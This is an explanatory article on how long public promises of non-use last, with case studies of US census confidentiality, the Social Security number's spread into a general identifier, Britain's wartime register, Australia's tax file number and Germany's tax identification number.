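# How long public promises about what a technology will never be used for last

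## What counts as a promise of non-use, and how is its lifespan measured?

When people fear how a technology will be used, the governments and companies introducing it often promise never to use it that way. Some of these promises have lasted for decades and others for only a few years. In 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed that promise from its published principles, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). During the Second World War, Congress suspended the US Census Bureau's promise to keep personal answers confidential, then restored it in 1947. The promise held in August 1980, when four FBI agents came to a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed questionnaires. The forms stayed in the Bureau's custody, according to its *Census Confidentiality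 and Privacy*, a history running to 2002.

A non-use promise is a public statement by whoever controls a technology or dataset that they will not use it for a named purpose, or will use it for one purpose only. President Taft made both kinds of promise in his proclamation for the 1910 census. He said the census's "sole purpose" was to compile general statistics, and he ruled out uses including taxation, army and jury service, regulating immigration and enforcing any law.

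Forecasts and descriptions of present practice can both sound like promises of non-use. An engineer who says that the police will never want a certain database is making a forecast, which can be wrong but can't be broken. Descriptions of present practice are easier to confuse with promises because the two often appear together. Google wrote in 2018 that it "will not design or deploy" AI for weapons, and a few lines later that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". The second sentence described Google's work at the time and did not commit the company to anything. The Census Bureau likewise describes its practice when it tells the public that it uses their information to produce statistics, but makes a promise when it says that the information "cannot be used against you by any government agency or court".

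A claim that a database is secure is about outsiders' access, so it is not a promise about how the owner will use the data. If a thief copies the database, the security claim was false, but the owner may have kept every promise about their own conduct. An owner can also hand a perfectly secured database to the police.

How much a promise excludes also depends on its exact wording. Google ruled out surveillance technology only where it violated "internationally accepted norms", so it could have built a good deal of such technology without breaking its word. In the same post, Google announced a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The pledge still counts as a promise, but Google openly kept the right to revise it.

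### The forms a promise takes

The strength of a form of promise depends mostly on how many people besides the maker must agree before the maker can go back on it.

A spoken assurance needs nobody's agreement. In 1840 Congress told the officials who took the census of manufactures to assure business owners that no names would appear in the published tables, and an owner who heard this had only the official's word to point to afterwards. A published policy puts the wording on record, so anyone can compare the publisher's conduct with it, but the publisher can still rewrite it alone. A contract term gives another party the right to sue. However, the people with most to fear from the excluded use are often not parties to the contract, and the two sides can renegotiate without them.

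Legal entrenchment means placing a promise in a statute, constitution or treaty so that its maker cannot change it alone. The confidentiality of the US census, for example, rests on a statute, Title 13 of the United States Code. According to the Census Bureau, Congress gathered the existing census laws into Title 13 in 1954. Congress can amend Title 13 by passing another law, but the Bureau cannot amend it. A constitutional rule is harder to change because most constitutions require more than an ordinary majority for an amendment.

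The strongest form is a technical design that makes the excluded use impossible. For example, an agency that never collected people's religion cannot hand over a list of believers. Many technical safeguards are much weaker because the maker has to keep applying them. Statistical agencies, for instance, can add "noise", or small random changes, to their published figures so that nobody can pick out individuals. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that a Trump administration order had banned the Census Bureau from using it. Noise is strictly a security measure, but any design that the maker or the maker's superior can switch off has the same weakness. Such a design belongs lower on the scale, next to whatever policy or law keeps it running.

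### How promises end

Google's deletion in 2025 was an open withdrawal, the easiest kind of ending to notice and date. Governments more often leave a promise in force but make an exception for certain users or circumstances. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act of 1942 made such an exception to the confidentiality of the census. According to the historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer, it set aside the confidentiality rules and let the Secretary of Commerce release individual records.

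Reinterpretation changes what a promise covers, sometimes without changing its wording. Taft had proclaimed that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering the census. In June 1917, officials running the military draft wanted names and ages from the returns. A government legal opinion held that the Census Bureau's director could supply them because it did not appear that the disclosure would harm anyone, though young men trying to avoid being sent to fight would presumably have disagreed.

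In a secret breach, the maker does what it promised not to do and conceals it. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes a wartime case of long concealment. In August 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, then maintained for decades that it had never released names. The 1942 Act had made the handover lawful, so this was the hidden use of an exception and not a breach in the strict sense. The Bureau had no record of the handover, and it took researchers some sixty years to find the memos about it in the files of the chief clerk of its parent department, Commerce.

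A promise can also end in two ways that are not its maker's fault. First, the technology or data may pass to a new owner who made no promise. The law sends census records to the National Archives, which opens them to the public after 72 years under a 1952 agreement, and anyone has been able to read the 1930 returns since April 2002. Second, a system that the promise does not cover may replace the original one, so a government could keep its census promise and still watch people closely. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, told Scientific American that credit card companies and electronic tollbooths now hold more detailed information for surveillance than the census does.

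### Measuring a lifespan

The lifespan of a promise is the time from its public announcement to the earliest of a known breach, an authorised exception that allows the excluded use, or a formal withdrawal.

In an invented example, a city installs number-plate cameras in January 2010 to collect a congestion charge, and promises that the police will never see the records. In January 2013 an official secretly passes a month of records to detectives. In January 2016 the council lets the police search the records in murder inquiries. In January 2022 the city formally drops the promise. The promise's lifespan is twelve years if measured to the withdrawal, six if measured to the exception, and three if measured to the breach. Under the rule, it is three years, because from 2013 the promise was no longer true for the drivers who had relied on it.

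Suppose a newspaper uncovers the 2013 handover only in 2020. Anyone measuring the lifespan in 2018 would have justifiably got six years from the evidence then available. After 2020 the figure drops to three, because a breach counts from the day it happened, not the day it was discovered. Such discoveries can only shorten a lifespan, so published figures for promises by secretive organisations are likely to be too high.

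The rule is harsh in one respect. A narrow exception for murder inquiries ends the count just as firmly as a full withdrawal would, so a lifespan means little unless the size of the exception is told along with it. Reinterpretation, transfer and replacement also need a decision:

- A ruling that lets through a use which the public would have understood the original words to exclude counts as an exception, from the date of the ruling.
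- A change of owner does not end a lifespan by itself. The new owner's first excluded use does, or the new owner's withdrawal of the promise.
- A second system never ends it, which flatters promises that have lost their practical value.
- If the maker renews a promise after it has ended, as Congress did for the census in 1947, the renewal is a new promise with its own starting date.

Many promises have no known end. If none of the three events had happened in the invented city by January 2026, its promise would be a surviving case with a lifespan of at least sixteen years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving these cases out discards the promises that did best. Suppose three promises ended after three, five and seven years and a fourth is still in force after forty. The average of the three that ended is five years. Counting the fourth as ending at forty raises the average to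 just under fourteen, which is still too low if the promise continues. Statistical methods for estimating lifespans from such mixed records treat the forty years as a minimum.

### Function creep

Many systems gradually spread, without any announcement, to purposes beyond the one for which they were accepted. This is usually called function creep, a term that criticizes the change as well as describing it. Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, asked why writers use the term where they might have said "innovation". In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he answers by defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

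Creep means more than growth. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, gives the example of a system that controls who may enter a company's premises. If the company installs the same system on three more doors, the system has expanded but still does the same job. If the company starts using the entry records to track attendance, and then the cameras to check whether workers wear face masks, each step may need only a small change to the software, but a system for keeping strangers out has become one for supervising staff. Koops argues that such a change looks like a little more of the same each time, although at some stage the system becomes a different kind of thing. People who call it creep are pointing out that difference and calling for the debate that didn't happen because each step was small.

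Function creep is hard to date when no single decision looked important. A promise of non-use names a use in advance, so the first recorded instance of that use provides a date. Without a promise, a system's uses can expand a long way, but there is no lifespan to measure.

### Why sincere promises stop holding

People sometimes break promises they meant to keep. One explanation, which economists call time inconsistency, is that the best plan to announce today can stop being the best plan to carry out tomorrow, even though the planner's aims have not changed.

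*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account. In one example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that the government will find it worthwhile to protect houses once they exist. They therefore build on the plain, and army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents have the same structure. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once the invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it.

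Data fits the pattern too. Suppose a city health register is worth 10 to the city if every resident joins, and letting the police search it would add 2. If residents expect police searches, half of them stay away, and the register is worth 6 with police access included. Before anyone has joined, the city does best to promise sincerely to keep the police out, because 10 is more than 6. Once everyone has joined, breaking the promise yields 12. Residents who foresee this will not believe the promise, so half of them stay away and the city ends up with 6.

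In Kydland and Prescott's mathematics, the best advance plan includes a term for how people's expectations of later policy affect what they do now. When the later date arrives, those decisions are in the past, so the term drops out and a different policy is best. Kydland and Prescott stated explicitly that policymakers who reason this way are not "stupid or evil". They proposed taking the choice away, with rules simple enough that any departure is obvious and institutions that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". This exception matters a great deal for non-use promises, since an emergency is when the excluded use is most tempting.

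The theory does not cover every broken promise. It assumes that people consider later uses before handing over data. Many don't, and the maker then loses little by being untrustworthy. The theory also doesn't rely on any change in what the maker wants, but a promise may be broken because a new government or chief executive wants something else.

Concern for its reputation could make the city keep its promise. If the city needs residents to sign up afresh every year, breaking the promise gains it 2 once and loses it 4 in every later year. It should keep its word unless it values each coming year at less than a third of the year before. North and Weingast (1989) explain in *Constitutions and Commitment* why reputation fails to protect promises in a crisis. They studied English kings, who could borrow money and refuse to repay it. A ruler fighting for survival cares little about borrowing on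 good terms ten years later, so he defaults for the immediate gain. War may also increase that gain. If police access were suddenly worth 20 to the city instead of 2, it would break the promise unless it valued each coming year at five sixths or more of the year before. Rulers also defaulted when they found someone else to borrow from. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend on a larger scale. An organisation that has already collected all the data it needs similarly has less reason to keep its promise.

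North and Weingast concluded that a ruler can make a promise believable either by building a record of good behaviour or by accepting constraints that prevent the ruler from breaking it, and that the record alone had very rarely been enough. Their evidence for constraints comes from the years after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the Crown began to need Parliament's assent to change its agreements. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which they took as a sign that lenders had come to trust the state. Historians dispute how sharp the break was. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) notes the critics' view that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply afterwards.

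Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepts that constraints help on average but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. In his account, their effect depends on who controls the power to block a change. English landowners, who filled Parliament, could have gained from a default that lowered their taxes. The state's creditors were safest when the Whig party, a coalition that included them, was in control, and interest rates moved with the party in power. In France in 1715, one proposal for limited government was meant to make repudiating the debt easier. If Stasavage is right, a statute protects a non-use promise only while people who would lose from the excluded use, or their political allies, can block its repeal.

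## How did the US Social Security number become a general identifier?

The US government began issuing Social Security numbers in November 1936 to record workers' earnings and later calculate their pensions. Names alone were not enough to tell workers apart. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), the Social Security Administration's history, repeats a news item of the time about New York's many Fred Smiths, who formed a company, Fred Smiths, Incorporated, to sort out who was who because creditors, courts and even friends kept confusing them. The agency had issued 548.3 million numbers by August 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Americans need one to pay taxes, open a bank account and get a driver's licence, among other things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* (2014).

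Of three statements about Social Security, only the one that the records would stay confidential was a promise of non-use. The others were that the number existed only to record earnings and that the card was "not for identification". People often describe the number's growth into a general identifier as a broken promise, but they tend to confuse these three statements.

### What the government said

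The claim about earnings comes from the agency's 2009 history, which describes tracking workers' earnings as the number's "sole purpose" in 1936. This is a later description of why the government created the number. The 1936 assurances that the agency's historians quote concern who could see the records, and none rules out other uses of the number. The number first entered the law through a regulation of 5 November 1936 from the Bureau of Internal Revenue, the tax authority.

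The "sole purpose" statement described what the number was for, but nobody promised to keep to it, so it has no lifespan as a promise. Workers received the first application forms on 24 November 1936, and by 15 January 1937 the Social Security Board, the Social Security Administration's predecessor, had decided that state unemployment insurance offices should use the number too. If the statement were counted as a promise, it would have lasted less than two months.

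The first Social Security cards did not carry the line "For Social Security Purposes -- Not For Identification". The agency added it in 1946 and dropped it from new cards in 1972. An advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare discussed the line in its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. According to the chapter *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, the line was a notice to anyone looking at a card that the card could not, by itself, prove who was holding it.

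The warning was sensible because until the 1970s the agency issued numbers on the applicant's word alone. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets that showed the real number of its vice president's secretary. Many buyers used the number as their own, and 5,755 people were using it in 1943.

The line is better understood as a warning to others than as a promise by the agency. State unemployment offices had used the number since 1937, and in 1943 President Roosevelt had ordered federal agencies to use it for new numbering systems. The agency can hardly have been promising in 1946 that nobody else would use a number that others were already using lawfully. The committee also found that no law had ever forbidden other uses, although many people believed that one did. The best evidence for a promise is the line's first half, "For Social Security purposes", which does sound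 like a limit. The agency changed it to "For Social Security and Tax Purposes" in 1961, when the tax service adopted the number, so a promise would have lasted fifteen years. A warning has no such lifespan, because the agency does not break it when other people ignore it. This one is still accurate, since the agency wrote in its 2009 history that the card does not establish its bearer's identity.

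The Board promised confidentiality to calm a real fear. On 1 November 1936, two days before a presidential election, the *New York Times* reported a speech at a political rally predicting that the government would number every worker "with metal identity tags". A manufacturer had offered the Board a metal card, but the Board had chosen paper in June. *The Evolution of Privacy and Disclosure Policy in the Social Security Administration* (Crank 1985) quotes the Board's replies. On 23 November the Board announced that only the worker, the worker's immediate family and the officials responsible for the files would have access to the information on the application form. On 10 December it added that the files would be open only to people with a "legitimate interest in the administration of the Social Security Act".

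These assurances did not stop anyone from asking people for their numbers, so the number could spread across the country even if the Board kept every file confidential.

### How the number spread

The Social Security Board took the first step toward wider use of its numbers. The Social Security Act had also set up state-run unemployment insurance, and each state needed a way to identify workers. *The Protection and Use of Information Obtained Under the Social Security Act* (Merriam, 1941) reports that the Board advised the states to use its numbers before it had issued any. Employers could then report wages to both programmes under one number. The Board also gave state offices carbon copies of workers' registration details, on condition that the governor asked in writing and the state agreed to use them only for unemployment insurance. All but one state accepted. As a result, many workers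 whose jobs Social Security did not cover received numbers. Some employers began to prefer applicants who had one, and within months the Board was issuing numbers to anyone who asked.

In 1943 the Civil Service Commission, which managed the federal workforce, wanted to number every federal employee and proposed using Social Security numbers. Roosevelt responded with Executive Order 9397, which required any federal agency setting up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals to "utilize exclusively the Social Security account numbers". The stated reason was economy, since a single system would save the government from building several.

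For almost two decades the order had little effect. It covered only new systems, and agencies with working files had no incentive to renumber them, according to a Social Security Administration staff paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Even the Civil Service Commission could not carry out its own plan. Most civil servants were outside Social Security and had no number, and the Commission failed to get the money it needed to issue them. The 1973 committee found no case of anyone using the order to make an agency adopt the number.

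Few organisations needed a common number while they kept their records on paper, because a clerk could usually find a file by name and address. Combining millions of records from different places by computer requires an identifier that is the same in all of them. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Social Security Number* (1977) gives the example of a bank that reports a customer's interest to the tax service. The tax service might have files on a hundred people named Arthur Klein, and it can use the number to find the right one.

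In 1961, after discussions with the Social Security Administration, the tax service decided to identify taxpayers by their Social Security numbers. Congress amended the tax code so that the Treasury could require an identifying number, and the service began using it for tax reporting in 1962. According to the 1973 committee, many people regarded this as the biggest single push towards general use. The decision also saved the Civil Service Commission's plan, because from November 1961 the government numbered its employees as an addition to the tax programme. According to the Social Security Administration's staff paper, tax use had "no relationship to the social security system as such", but officials had considered it "entirely appropriate".

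Each new user then made the number more attractive to the next, because more people had one:

- In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, and enrolment meant giving a number to people aged 65 or over who had none.
- The Defense Department made the number its military identification number in 1969, according to the agency's history, although Route Fifty (1999) dates the decision to 1967. Service members already had numbers, since Social Security had covered them since 1957.
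- In 1970 Congress required banks, savings associations and securities dealers to collect their customers' numbers, so that tax and criminal investigators could follow money through their records.
- In 1976 Congress allowed states to demand the number for taxes, public assistance, driver's licences and vehicle registration. It mainly wanted to help state child-support offices trace absent parents.
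- The welfare reform law of 1996 put the number on professional licences, marriage licences, divorce decrees and death certificates, among other documents, again largely to help collect child support.

Some uses of the Social Security number started before any federal law mentioned them. The University of North Carolina made it the student number in 1964, and Virginia began using it as the driver's licence number in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security Number Isn't a Private Affair*. No law prevented private organisations from using it.

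The Social Security number was created to record wages, but its use spread to young children in small steps. In 1986 Congress required a number for any dependant over five listed on a tax return. It lowered the age to two in 1988 and to one in 1990. Meanwhile, the Social Security Administration had begun letting parents request a number when they registered a birth, and by 2009 more than 90 per cent did so.

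This was function creep, but Congress or a named agency took most of these steps openly, and nearly all of them had an ordinary administrative reason. No one ever decided whether the United States should have a universal identifier.

### Why attempts to stop it failed

The Social Security Administration set up a task force on other uses of the number in 1970. The following year the task force reported that the number had "ceased to be merely a 'social security number'" and proposed a "cautious and conservative" policy under which the agency would do nothing to promote wider use. This was a weak remedy, because other organisations could adopt the number without the agency's encouragement. Congress also widened the number's use in 1972, when it authorised the agency to assign numbers to all legally admitted immigrants and everyone who received or applied for a federal benefit.

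The 1973 committee wanted to halt the drift towards using the Social Security number as a general identifier. It listed the qualities a universal identifier should have and found that the number lacked several. More than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers. The number also had no check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others, so a mistyped number usually looked valid. Organisations were choosing it anyway "because it is available". The committee feared that a common number would tempt them to link their files, at a time when people had almost no right to see, correct or object to what was in them. It recommended that nobody should lose a benefit for refusing to give the number unless federal law required them to give it.

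Congress adopted this recommendation, including the exception, in section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974. Federal, state and local agencies could no longer deny people a legal right or benefit for refusing to give their Social Security number. The ban did not apply where a federal statute required disclosure, or where an agency already required the number for a record system under rules made before 1975. It also did not cover private companies.

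The Privacy Protection Study Commission described section 7 as no more than a moratorium. For the states, it lasted less than two years. A law of October 1976 let them demand the number for licences and welfare, and declared any conflicting earlier federal law "null, void, and of no effect". Section 7 bound agencies, but Congress could make exceptions by statute, and it later did so for food stamps, school lunches, student loans and blood donors. Stasavage's point about who can block a repeal helps explain these exceptions, because each new law had an obvious beneficiary, such as a child owed support, while the loss of privacy was spread across everybody.

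There was also a reasonable case for using the number. The Commission pointed out that an office that mixes up two people's files can wrongly refuse one of them a benefit, so accurate identification protects individuals as well as officials. It found nothing uniquely objectionable about the Social Security number and thought any other identifier used as widely would have drawn the same complaints.

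Identity theft eventually forced a partial retreat from using the number as a general identifier. Many organisations were treating it as a password while others were printing it on cards. In 2004 it appeared on some 42 million Medicare cards. Congress banned states from showing it on driver's licences that year, and on 18 November 2008 President George W. Bush amended Roosevelt's order so that federal agencies "may", rather than "shall", use the number for new systems.

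Like the original order, the change had little effect on how widely the number was used. It left in place the many statutes that required the number, and replacing the number was expensive. The Medicare agency estimated in 2006 that removing it from Medicare cards would cost over $300 million, and by 2012 the estimate was as high as $845 million. Medicare only began issuing cards without the number in 2018. These reforms mostly made the number less visible. Agencies still needed a common label to match their records, which is why the Social Security Administration, in its 2009 history of the number, called it "highly unlikely" that such use would ever cease entirely.

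### What happened to the confidentiality promise

In June 1937, the Social Security Board turned its assurances about the records into its first regulation. *Regulation No. 1* (1937) required staff to refuse to hand over records, even under subpoena. It allowed disclosure to people claiming benefits, to Treasury staff collecting the programme's taxes and to state unemployment offices. It also allowed any other disclosure that the Board expressly authorised.

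In 1939 Congress put the rule into a statute, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. But Congress kept the Board's power to make exceptions. Disclosure was illegal "except as the Board may by regulation prescribe", so the law restrained the Board's clerks much more than the Board itself.

Sharing information with state unemployment offices did not break the promise, because unemployment insurance was part of the Social Security Act. The first clear exception came in March 1939, when the Board opened its records to staff of the Railroad Retirement Board, which administered a separate pension law. The confidentiality promise had lasted about two years and four months. The exception was very small and had a good reason, since many railway workers had also held jobs under Social Security and officials needed to combine the two records. Merriam, who worked for the Board, insisted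 in 1941 that there had been "no departure from the basic principle". But by then the Board was also exchanging information about claims with the Veterans Administration, so even if the railway exception is not counted, the promise lasted no more than about five years.

Later exceptions were more threatening to the people in the files. For the most part, the agency shared information only where it thought the person would want it to. Crank, an official at the agency, counted four departures from this policy between 1939 and 1979. They covered national security, immigration, income tax and parents who had deserted children on public assistance. The immigration exception rests on the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952.

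The agency resisted ordinary police requests for longer. The law required people to give the agency information that might incriminate them, and it worried that they would be less frank if the police could read their answers. Under its 1980 rules, it would help with a violent crime only after the person had been indicted or convicted.

By then the 1939 statute had lost much of its force. In 1976 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records, so that a confidentiality statute could justify refusing a request only if it left officials no discretion or set out particular criteria for withholding. The 1939 statute did neither, because it let the Board make exceptions as it saw fit. The Board's successor could therefore no longer rely on the statute to refuse requests. It had to argue instead that releasing personal records would be a "clearly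 unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", which was harder to prove.

The Privacy Act of 1974 offered a different protection, a form of purpose limitation. One of its exceptions lets an agency disclose personal data without consent for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the data. Agencies publish their own lists of these "routine uses". The Social Security Administration (2024) has established several that let it confirm people's numbers to third parties.

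In 2025 the second Trump administration gave more people access to Social Security records and used the records in new ways. A federal judge in Maryland barred the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team the president had created, from the Social Security Administration's personal data, but in June the Supreme Court lifted that bar while the case continued. The Associated Press reported in April that the administration was pressuring more than 6,000 immigrants to leave the country by falsely listing them as dead, which cancelled their numbers and made it very hard for them to work.

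The Department of Homeland Security then rebuilt SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, so that it could use Social Security data to check whether voters were citizens. Since 2004, the Social Security Administration had checked names and partial Social Security numbers against its records for states when people without a driver's licence registered to vote. Those earlier checks confirmed only that the details matched, not that the person was a citizen.

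On 22 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in creating a centralised database of Americans' private information (WCBI, *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, 2026). Another federal judge reached a conflicting decision. In *A federal judge just made it harder to catch illegal immigrants voting*, Mares and von Spakovsky (2026) accused the courts in Washington of ignoring the law and obstructing election security. The Society for the Rule of Law, a legal group, asked the Supreme Court to keep the database shut down. It argued that the government had not shown how checking voters was compatible with the reason for collecting the data (Checks & Balances, *SRL Files Amicus Brief Defending the Integrity of Social Security Data*, 2026). The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the Department of Homeland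 Security to bring the database back before the November midterm elections (Law360, *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*).

In 2026 the government wanted to use the Social Security Administration to check voters' citizenship, which has very little to do with calculating pensions. It had precedents for both parts of this task, because Congress had involved the agency in immigration matters since 1952 and in voter registration since 2004.

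## What happened to single-purpose identity numbers in other countries?

Other governments made clearer statements about their identity numbers than the United States had made about the Social Security number. Australia's Treasurer said in 1988 that only the Tax Office would identify its clients by their tax file numbers, and Germany wrote a similar limit into its tax code. India told residents they could choose whether to join Aadhaar, its biometric identity system. Britain promised that its wartime register would end when the emergency did. In Hungary, judges ruled in 1991 that the state could not have an all-purpose personal number.

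### Britain's wartime register

On 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the Minister of Health, Walter Elliot, asked the House of Commons to approve a register of the whole population. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates, he wanted to replace "the stale census statistics of 1931" so the government could organise the workforce, distribute food and keep evacuated families in touch. Everyone would get an identity card with a unique code, so officials could tell a John Smith evacuated to Norfolk from every other John Smith. One member, Sir Herbert Williams, called much of the plan "pure unadulterated nonsense" and suggested branding people at birth with something like a car number. Households filled in their forms on 29 September.

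In *Identity cards in Britain*, the historian Jon Agar lists three declared uses for this register in 1939 (national service, national security and food rationing) and says that 39 government agencies were using its records eleven years later. People often cite these figures as growth from three purposes to 39, but several agencies can share one purpose, so the number of purposes may have grown much less than that. It did grow, since people came to need the card to open a Post Office savings account or collect a parcel, and officials used it to check pension claims.

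The law did not stop any of this. The UK Parliament's *National Registration Act, 1939* names no purposes. It made it a crime for the register's staff to pass on what they learned, except for criminal proceedings or to anyone the minister or the Registrar-General authorised. Its only firm limit was that it would expire when the King declared the emergency over. The King would act on ministers' advice, so ministers could decide when to keep their promise to end the system.

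The register had no promised purpose, so no exact lifespan can be given for a limit on its use. If the three declared uses that Agar lists are treated as a limit, that limit lasted less than ten years, because the National Health Service, which opened in July 1948, took its patient numbers from the register.

Some of the spread was deliberate. Sylvanus Vivian, the Registrar-General who designed the system, had watched the public lose interest in an earlier register during the First World War. He concluded in 1934 that a new one would need a "parasitic vitality", drawn from institutions that people could not avoid. Rationing supplied it, because anyone renewing a ration book had to show an identity card, and anyone who moved house had to take both to the local food office, which reported the new address to the register. The checks could be weak. One man told a member of the House of Lords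 that he could not get a ration book because he had lost his card. An office in the next street gave him a new card without asking for proof of identity.

The police also got into the habit of asking for cards. In 1950 PC Muckle stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, and asked for his card, as he routinely did under standing orders. Willcock refused, arguing that the Act had lapsed because the emergency was over. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed. According to a summary of *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, decided on 26 June 1951, the judges held that the Act was still in force because no order had ended it.

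Willcock lost, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police in his judgment for using a security law on ordinary motorists. According to a minister in Hansard (1951), the Metropolitan Police had told its officers within a week to demand cards only when "absolutely necessary", for example when they suspected a serious crime or desertion.

Goddard repeated his complaint in the House of Lords a month later. He said the Act had been "passed as a temporary Act" and the government was keeping it as a permanent one. If departments wanted the powers, he said, they should ask Parliament for them. In the same debate, Lord Reading pointed out that in October 1950 ministers had ended another emergency law with an identical expiry clause, so the government was apparently treating the same emergency as over for one law but not the other (Hansard, 1951).

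The government's spokesman, Lord Shepherd, replied that the Cold War was an emergency too. He said the register had helped bring some 10,000 men into the forces in two or three years, and that a new one would take twelve months to compile if war came. He also said that without the cards people would stop reporting their moves and the register could not be maintained.

A new Conservative government abolished the cards on 21 February 1952. The Minister of Health expected this to save about 1,500 staff and £500,000, according to Hansard (1952). By October the estimated saving for that year was about £1 million, less about £150,000 for a separate health service register.

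### Why Britain stopped

Agar attributes the end of the system to Goddard's criticism and the gradual easing of rationing. He also says Willcock's case prompted a civil service review, which found that the register cost £800,000 a year and saved at most £722,000. However, archival records cited by the political scientist Christine Bellamy in *Why no population register in peacetime* show that a committee was already taking evidence on the register's future in December 1949, before PC Muckle stopped Willcock. Bellamy argues that money and the organisation of government departments were decisive. Her account fits the dates better, although the court case may well have made abolition more popular.

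Cost was one reason Britain abolished its national register, which had to track everybody's address. In *The Paradox of National Registration in a Liberal State* (2019), Bellamy observes that such a register is valuable only while it is accurate and complete, which requires the whole population to keep complying. A Social Security number needs far less upkeep because it stays the same when its holder moves. By 1952, British departments could also get much of the information they wanted from national insurance records. The Act also provided for its own expiry, so ministers could abolish the register without changing dozens of other laws.

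Britain abolished the parts of the system that were expensive or that people resented, but it kept the numbers. The health service went on using them under another name to stop doctors claiming payment twice for the same patient, because issuing new ones would have taken money and labour.

### Australia's tax file number

The Australian government proposed a national identity card, the Australia Card, in 1985 and withdrew it in September 1987 after a public outcry. It then asked Parliament to expand the use of the tax file number, which the Tax Office had used since the 1930s, so that people would quote it to employers and banks. Because voters had just rejected an all-purpose identifier, ministers were unusually explicit about what the tax file number would not be used for.

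Roger Clarke (1991), in *The Tax File Number Scheme*, collected the Australian government's assurances about the number. On 25 May 1988 the Treasurer announced that the Tax Office would be "the only government agency which uses the tax file number" to identify and register its clients. In September he told Parliament that no other agency would be able to use the number "for any registration system of its own". In a December brochure, the Tax Office told the public that "only the Tax Office can use your number and only for tax purposes".

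The brochure was wrong when it came out. Australia's *Taxation Laws Amendment (Tax File Numbers) Act 1988*, which became law on 25 November, gave the scheme three purposes. Two concerned income tax, but the third was to help administer students' contributions towards their university courses, a charge the government had insisted was a fee and not a tax.

Privacy guidelines limited the number's use to "taxation law", a term broader than it sounds, because an earlier statute defined it as any law that the Commissioner of Taxation administers. Giving the Commissioner a new law to administer therefore widened the permitted uses of the number. The Tax Office had been collecting child maintenance since 1987, for instance, so it could use tax file numbers to find parents who had not paid.

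Further extensions followed quickly. According to Clarke, in late 1989 Parliament required people to quote the number to receive unemployment and sickness benefits. Until then, people who withheld their number had only faced a higher tax rate. The attachments to the Treasurer's original announcement had mentioned these benefits, on the grounds that tax law treated the recipients as employees. In February 1990 the government extended the requirement to more welfare claimants, and in August to nearly everyone else who received a federal benefit, including old-age pensioners and first-time home buyers.

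In August the minister argued mainly that, since staff already checked claimants' incomes by hand, it "made sense to cut these costs". The government also hoped to catch people drawing two incompatible benefits, although the minister conceded that net overpayments, including fraud, came to only about 0.1 per cent of payments. The Department of Social Security, which had argued during the Australia Card debate that a common number would not help it much, had since changed its position.

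Measured strictly, the promise lasted six months, from the Treasurer's announcement to the Act that allowed the number to be used for student charges. If student charges are excluded, it lasted about eighteen months, until the first compulsory welfare use. Clarke, a critic of the Australia Card, called the assurances "worthless".

That is a fair verdict on the assurances, but the law did impose some limits. The 1988 Act made it an offence to demand or record a tax file number without authority, and according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulation of Tax File Numbers*, federal law still restricts both. No such general ban stopped American businesses from adopting the Social Security number. The Parliament of Australia's *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990*, which took effect in January 1991, let the tax and benefit agencies compare their files, but set detailed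 conditions:

- The agencies could run no more than nine rounds of matching a year, and could not exchange the data over an online connection.
- An agency had to destroy a match within 90 days unless it had decided to act on it or investigate.
- Before cutting a benefit, the agency normally had to explain why and give the person 21 days to object.

These rules governed how agencies could use the number, but the list of permitted uses kept growing. In 1999 the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of Tax File Numbers* found that quoting the number was in effect mandatory for more than five million people who received income support or owed student debt. Twelve years after the Australia Card's defeat, the auditors suggested exploring a common client number across government agencies. The section of Australia's *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936* that originally listed three purposes now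 lists about thirty, including paid parental leave and the administration of the Migration Act.

### Germany's tax identification number

Germany's limit lasted longer. A 2003 law created a permanent tax number for every resident, and the authorities began assigning the numbers in July 2007. Section 139b of the Fiscal Code, the general tax statute, let tax offices use the number for their own work. Other bodies could use it only to exchange data with the tax offices or where another law expressly allowed it, so an ordinary statute could always open the number to new uses.

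Some early new uses of the number stayed within the letter of the rule. From 2016, for example, parents had to give the number to receive child benefit, which German law largely treats as part of income tax. The Register Modernisation Act of 28 March 2021 clearly broke with the rule by making the tax number a common key for about fifty public registers, including those for residents, driving licences and pensions. The government wanted people to supply a document only once, after which offices would fetch it from each other, and this requires a common key.

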